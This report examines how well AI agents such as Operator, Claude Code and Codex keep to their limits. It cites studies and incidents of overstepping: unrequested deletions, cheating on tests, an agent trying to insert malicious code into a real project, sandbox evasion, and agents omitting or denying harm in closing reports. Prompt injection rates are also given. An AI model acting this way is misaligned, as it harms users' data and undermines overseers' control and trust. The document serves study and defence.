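ChatGPT agent had a monthly quota of 40 requests on most paid plans and 400 on the most expensive one. Only the request that started a task counted, so a single request could cover five clicks or five hundred. The quota limited recurring jobs more effectively, because each scheduled run counted as a request. A daily job would have used at least 30 of the 40 requests in most months.

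Even so, automated tasks in Atlas, a browser OpenAI offered until August 2026, tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Whatever the cause, an outsider can't rely on a limit that nobody has published. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) advertises that a later product, ChatGPT Work, can keep working on a project for hours.

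### How often Operator made mistakes and asked first

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of the model before OpenAI added any safeguards. The testers used 100 prompts that resembled the tasks they expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item.

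A sample of 100 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If each error came from a different prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 21%. The prompts also reflected OpenAI's guess about what people would ask for, because the product had no users yet.

A second test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, this time with the safeguards in place. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, so it missed about one in twelve. If those misses are independent, the chance of at least one unconfirmed action in ten such tasks is

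1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

The system card doesn't report how often the model asked needlessly.

A missed confirmation causes harm only if the action is also wrong. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but didn't explain the calculation. The estimate is close to the 92%, so it may depend on users catching nearly every error they see. Someone approving a medication reminder could easily overlook a wrong date. Wrong actions and missed confirmations may also occur together, since a model that misreads a page may choose the wrong item and fail to identify the next button as the one that places the order.

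Other safeguards also had gaps. Operator refused 94% of a set of artificial high-risk requests. Of 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions, 23% worked on Operator with safeguards in place, compared with 62% without them. The monitoring model caught all but one of 77 attempted injections and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary screen in 300.

These results come from early 2025. OpenAI soon replaced the model with a version of its reasoning model o3 that had extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes the confirmations but doesn't say how often the model fails to ask. In December 2026, OpenAI said that dots, its newest personal agents, had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the statement, which doesn't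 include a rate either. An outsider can't tell from these descriptions whether the 92% has risen or fallen.

### The cloud browser and dots

At launch, the cloud browser had tighter limits than Operator. OpenAI restricted it to public pages, and a task stopped if a website required a sign-in or a payment. The ban on signing in lasted about seven weeks. Since August 25, users have been able to enter a password through a secure form, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The model doesn't see the password, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. An account the user signed in to for one booking may therefore still be available during an unrelated task the next day.

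The cloud browser gives users more control over where the agent goes. By default, it asks permission before visiting a new website, and users can allow or block particular sites. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, permission to visit a site is separate from approval of an important action there, such as confirming a booking. ChatGPT is "designed to request confirmation" for those actions, much as Operator was.

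The agent can keep working after the user has closed the computer. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention watch mode, which would be hard to combine with work in the background. Users can still take over when the agent gets stuck, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a frozen interface sometimes prevented this.

ChatGPT Work can also control tabs in the user's own Chrome browser. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* explains that this lets it act on sites where the user is already signed in, such as Gmail. This setup lacks the separation that a remote browser provides.

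Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, have their own cloud browsers and work towards a user's goals between conversations. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that their background research uses read-only tools, which can't send messages or control the browser, so this research has an enforced limit on actions.

Dots can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13, 2026, for some American subscribers. The user sees the merchant, the items and the total, then authorises the payment with a check such as Face ID or Touch ID, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). The model can't supply a fingerprint, so this approval doesn't depend on the model to request it, as Operator's confirmations do.

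### Why websites are harder than repositories

Anyone can check a coding job by rerunning its saved tests, but repeating a purchase to check it would place a second order. Prices and availability may also have changed, so repeating a search may not show whether the agent found the cheapest flight. The best evidence is usually a record from the other party, such as a booking number or an email from the shop. OpenAI tells Wallet users to look for the merchant's confirmation, because approving a payment doesn't guarantee that the order went through.

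The agent's own record may be incomplete. ChatGPT agent kept screenshots with the conversation until the user deleted them, but the compliance logs OpenAI gave organisations left out individual actions.

Operator's actions leave no version history to restore. A user usually can't retrieve an email that someone has read, and needs the shop's cooperation to return a purchase. A missed confirmation is therefore more serious than in a code repository.

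The permitted actions are also hard to list. A coding agent's harness receives a command by name and can allow the test command while refusing others. Operator's actions were clicks at positions on a screen. Clicking "Continue" may open a new page on one website and place an order on another, so a rule would need to specify what every button does, and websites change without warning. Listing permitted websites is much easier, but permitting a single email site lets an agent read, send and delete messages.

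Connected apps avoid part of this problem because their actions have names. Before an action runs, OpenAI may show the user a card that identifies the app and the proposed action. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the cloud browser when one supports the task, which is good advice for anyone who wants limits they can check.

### Booking a table

Consider a request to book a table for four on Friday at 7:30 pm, at no more than $50 a person. The price limit looks precise, but its meaning depends on what it includes. At a restaurant with a $45 set menu, 9% tax and a 20% service charge, the bill is

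4 × $45 × (1 + 0.09 + 0.20) = $232.20,

or about $58 each. The agent could look at the menu price and report success, while the user would find the bill too high. If there is no set menu, the agent can't guarantee any price, because the guests haven't ordered yet.

The booking itself can also cost money. If the restaurant charges $25 for each guest who doesn't turn up, a reservation for four that is free to make still puts $100 at risk. The request therefore needs two limits, perhaps $50 a person for the set menu, including tax and service, and $40 in total for any deposit and cancellation fees.

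The job is complete when the restaurant's own confirmation shows the right date, time and number of guests. The only lasting change should be one reservation, with no new account or newsletter subscription. If the page freezes after the agent clicks "Book", a second click might reserve a second table, so the agent should look for a confirmation and, if it can't find one, stop and tell the user. With a 15-minute deadline, the agent should not start a new booking in the last two minutes, because the run could end before it learns whether the booking worked.

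Operator would usually have found a table and asked the user before booking it. The user could have checked the price then, but OpenAI did not describe any software that would compare the price with the limit. If the restaurant required a card, the user would normally have had to enter it and might have noticed the fee. The risk was greater on a site with a saved card, where one unconfirmed click could commit the user to $100.

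The cloud browser handles the job in much the same way, except that the user first approves the booking site. A dot would need the user's authorisation to pay a deposit through Wallet, but the user would have to notice if the amount was too high. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that OpenAI plans to add spending limits later.

A cautious user can ask only for a list of available tables and then book one themselves. If the agent is signed out and has no contact details or card, it cannot book at many restaurants. Its output is then text that a person can use or ignore, as with Drexler's translation system.

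### The verdict on Operator and its successor

The table applies the relevant parts of the checklist to the booking job, with default settings and all the limits written in the prompt. The verdicts are based on OpenAI's descriptions of the two products.

| Part | Operator, early 2025 | Cloud browser, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task:** completion | Stated | Stated |
| **Task:** websites | Partly enforced: OpenAI blocked some | Enforced: the user approves each new site |
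| **Task:** actions on a website | Stated | Stated |
| **Task:** accounts and cards | Partly enforced: the user entered passwords and card details, but could stay signed in | Partly enforced: the user enters passwords, but stays signed in |
| **Task:** approval before booking | Stated | Stated |
| **Task:** side effects | Partly enforced: the user's own files were out of reach | Partly enforced: the user's own files are out of reach |
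| **Task:** if blocked | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** deadline | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** what remains | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** tokens | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** money | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** resuming and increases | Stated | Stated |

Operator was not a bounded service, and by default the cloud browser isn't one either. Both set some firm limits on where the agent can act, but what it does on a permitted website depends mainly on the model and the user. Neither has an enforced deadline or a spending limit for each task. Dots fit the definition even less, since TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* describes them as taking ongoing actions instead of waiting for individual prompts.

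Operator has no deadline, and adding one is harder than it is for a coding agent. Users of Claude Code and Codex can run the agent in a container and destroy it after an hour, but Operator's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers. Users can stop a task by hand, but OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a timer that would stop one automatically.

Operator comes closest to a bounded service when it searches one approved website while signed out. It can't misuse an account or charge a card, so a run that goes on too long would probably waste only part of the user's plan allowance. To qualify, the service would still need an enforced limit on time and usage. OpenAI capped the number of steps in its tests of Operator, so it could presumably offer users a similar setting.

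## How often agents go beyond the limits they are given

By default, most of the limits on Claude Code, Codex and Operator are just instructions, so they hold only when the model follows them. Researchers have just begun to measure how often it does. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only one paper on coding agents that take unrequested actions during harmless tasks. More studies came out in the autumn, and several accidents made the news. Most of this evidence concerns permitted actions and side effects. There is less on where a task ends, very little on resources and almost nothing on time.

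### Unrequested actions on harmless tasks

The paper in that survey is by Qu and colleagues, who also ran the test in which Claude Code deleted the only copy of some credentials. That test was one of 500 scenarios in which the user makes a harmless request that the agent can complete without crossing any boundary. Qu and colleagues turned off the approval prompts, ran four coding agents a total of about 7,500 times, and used a program to search the logs for actions outside the authorised scope. The table gives the share of runs with at least one such action, for the three models they tested in all four agents.

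| Agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 crossed a boundary far more often in Anthropic's own product than in any other. The model and scenarios were the same, so the gap between 27.7% and 1.1% must come mainly from the harness. This is a good reason to judge configurations rather than models. OpenHands, an open-source agent, tends to ask the user before it continues. Asking seems to have had little effect on how many tasks it completed, since all four agents completed between 70% and 75%, although Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out.

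A person reviewed 50 of the checking program's results. About a quarter of the flagged runs in that sample contained no breach, and the program had not missed any breaches. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

Without a written scope, the breach rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, another company's model. With Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. Both results come from 76 hand-picked scenarios. In the larger set, where the style of the prompt, the number of distractions and other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A sentence about scope takes little effort to add and is probably worth including, but it may prevent far fewer breaches than the hand-picked scenarios suggest.

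### Leftover files, changed settings and wasted computing

Agents also overstep in smaller ways. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, gave coding agents routine jobs based on 115 real code repositories, such as writing a function, moving a file or running a test. They compared the files before and after each run. A language model acted as judge and read the logs to decide whether the agent had changed its environment needlessly, wasted computing power or failed at the job. These are the results for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5:

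| What went wrong | Limit it concerns | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed unrelated files | Permitted actions | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted files without need | Permitted actions | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Left unrequested new files | Side effects | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Changed the environment without need | Side effects | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
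| Used excessive computing power | Resources | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.0% |
| Did not achieve the task | Finish line | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Many of the files behind the 79% are probably test scripts that the agent wrote and didn't remove, so the figure may be less alarming than it looks. Running the agent in a disposable copy of the project would get rid of them. The deletions are more serious. Some jobs asked the agent to find and remove one file that didn't belong, and agents sometimes removed the wrong one, which may account for much of the 12%.

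The figures on computing power are the closest these studies come to testing a resource limit, but they measure waste rather than whether agents kept to a token budget. The judge flagged runs with endless loops, very large files, or failed commands that the agent kept repeating. It agreed with human reviewers about wasted computing 93.5% of the time, so a rate of 1.5% could be mostly error. It agreed with them only 72% of the time about whether the agent had achieved the task, which makes the last row the least reliable. Ye and Tan's trials remain better evidence on whether agents keep to budgets.

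Do and colleagues also tried to reduce these problems in two other agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written rules in the prompt barely changed the average rate of misbehaviour, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% in the other, OpenHands. Narrower tools chosen for each job, together with the relevant rules, lowered the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%. OpenHands improved less, and it could still get around the narrow tools by using its ordinary file editor and shell.

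### Rebuilding real accidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, started from published reports of harm by AI agents. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, some of them in more than one form, which gave 108 replications. Nearly all have a version with the hazard that the report blames and a matching version without it. If *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard, the two versions together give an estimate of

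P(*h* | *H* present) − P(*h* | *H* removed).

Comparing runs with and without the hazard shows whether the hazard caused the harm or the task alone would have led to it. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

These figures come from a simple harness that Wang and colleagues wrote. They also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on ten of the replications, three times each, with approval prompts off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all from the same accident. The user's computer held only placeholders for files in Apple's iCloud storage, and the agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Both products made this mistake in all three runs of that replication and did no harm in the other nine, so the 10% average doesn't describe any single replication well. With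 only 27 runs per product across those nine, the results are still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 12% in them.

In most of these cases, the agent did not knowingly disobey. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two of the models and found none in which the agent's text named the hazard before it acted. This helps explain why repeating a rule had so little effect. In the replications that the models failed most often, repeating the rule in the user's message reduced the share of harmful runs from 85–98% to 67–80%. A warning after each tool result worked better if it stated both the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database. With such warnings, Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, while the other models did so in up to 62%.

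Requiring a simulated user to confirm actions worked better still, with the five models causing no harm in 135 runs. This simulated user approved only what the task called for, and a tired person will be less consistent. Confirmation also meant that less work was finished. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any added defence.

In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a user told an assistant built with OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. When the harness shortened the conversation, the assistant lost that instruction and went on to delete more than 200 emails. Shortening the conversation would not have removed a permission setting that let the assistant read emails but not delete them.

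The replications also show why an outsider should not rely on an agent's closing message. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49.

### Cheating at the finish line

An agent can also cheat while keeping to its permitted files and commands. For example, the checkout agent might fake a pass by recognising the test inputs, yet edit only the checkout service, run only the test command and stay within its hour and its 2 million tokens. The only limit it would have broken is the completion condition.

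One benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

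Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the results harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't judge how realistic the scenarios are. The tracker ranks models, but Qu and colleagues' results suggest that the same model may behave quite differently inside Claude Code or Codex.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher figures. It tracks shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Opus 5.5, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, and the next lowest was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, told IT Brew that instructions like "Do your own work" can sometimes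 manage the problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines "cheating" differently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model cheats if it leaves the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All the models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the target or searched online for solutions, while Claude models got around sandbox restrictions. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model that reads the logs may miss some cases. These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the checkout agent that fakes its test results would count as cheating at Gray Swan but might not at AISI unless the rules forbade it.

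### A British test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI ran the test, a cybersecurity challenge, 122 times across seven models, and an agent took such action in 10 of those runs. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

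The task limited the agents to solving one challenge. But *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off. The most important limit was therefore stated but not technically enforced. A network rule that allowed connections only to the challenge's own machines would have blocked the attack on the project, whatever the model tried to do.

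The project's developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring during tests. It also scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI stressed that its test conditions differ from commercial use, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, so the incident is weak evidence about how often Claude Code attacks strangers. It is still good evidence that describing an agent's task cannot replace limiting its network access.

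Anthropic has reported four incidents with a related cause, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Trying to open an outside web page before the run would have revealed that the limit described in the prompt was not enforced.

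Newer models may be better at staying inside a sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

### Three deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business that had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. SaaStr had stated the limit in its instructions, but the agent had credentials for the live database.

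A rule on commands might not have helped. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the destructive command is the ordinary one for running the tests, because the test setup rebuilds a table in the live database. The checkout checklist also allows the test command. The limit on accounts would have prevented this deletion, because it gives the agent no credentials and no connections. The reconstruction supports this, since current models erased the live records in about half of the runs, but in none of the 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database. Claude Code and Codex did better than the average model, as both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each.

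On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* gives the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. To fix this, it used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but worked across the company's whole cloud account, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. One request deleted the storage volume that held both the live data and the backups. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newest surviving backup was three months old.

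The agent had a standing rule not to run destructive commands unless someone requested them. As quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the rule was about git, the program that manages versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through the cloud provider. A model could therefore have followed the rule to the letter and still deleted the volume. Either restricting the token to the staging environment or requiring a person to approve any deletion in the cloud account would have prevented the loss. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it gave a contrite answer about guessing. This answer is poor evidence of the cause because the model produced it after the fact and in reply to a leading question.

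In the third case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders elsewhere on the computer. A command that seems to empty one folder can therefore empty another. The limit on files would have blocked this if the operating system had enforced it on the files' real location rather than on the path in the command. On Windows, that would have required the Linux layer or a container.

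Codex users on Windows have reported similar losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists one case in which the Codex app deleted files from a user's Documents, Dropbox and desktop folders after its sandbox had access errors. In another, several command shells in a row misinterpreted an instruction to remove one folder, and Codex emptied the whole workspace.

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and Claude Code deleted 48,000 files at about 470 a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to step in.

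### From test rates to everyday use

Test scenarios tempt agents to overstep more than most real work does. Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent crossed more boundaries in it than a scripted cautious one, so every scenario offers an opportunity to overstep. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) uses 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, even though it was also the more capable hacker. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but few users give their agents tasks that can't be completed within scope.

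To estimate how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use, one would also have to know how often such opportunities arise. If a share *s* of ordinary runs contains one, and the agent takes it with probability *q*, then the share of runs with a breach is roughly

*p* ≈ *s* × *q*.

This leaves out breaches in runs without such an opportunity, which seem to be rare, judging by the rate of 1% or less in Wang and colleagues' versions without the hazard. The tests measure only *q*, not how often runs offer an opportunity. With Claude Code's 27.7% as *q*, about 0.3% of runs will involve a breach if one run in a hundred offers an opportunity, and about 5.5% will if one in five does.

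TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a rate that looks small adds up. With ten opportunities a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat about once every twelve days, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would cheat every two or three days. Ten is only an illustration, and the actual number surely differs between a developer who fixes typos and one who manages servers.

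The rates may also be too low, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the news story behind a replication. Three models could name the right story from the opening of only 12 of the 108 replications, but a model can suspect a test without knowing which story inspired it.

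News reports can't show how often agents exceed their limits, because they cover accidents but not the runs that went well. Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more careless, but people also used them far more, and journalists had learned to look for such stories. The companies have the missing numbers but mostly publish other data. Anthropic's study of real sessions measured how long Claude Code worked and how closely people supervised it, while OpenAI measured Operator's errors on prompts it had written before the product had users.

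Anthropic could publish a better measure without much trouble, because auto mode already counts the actions its classifier blocks. The number of blocked actions per thousand runs would show how often Claude Code tries something that a second model classifies as out of bounds, although it would include false alarms and miss every breach the classifier lets through.
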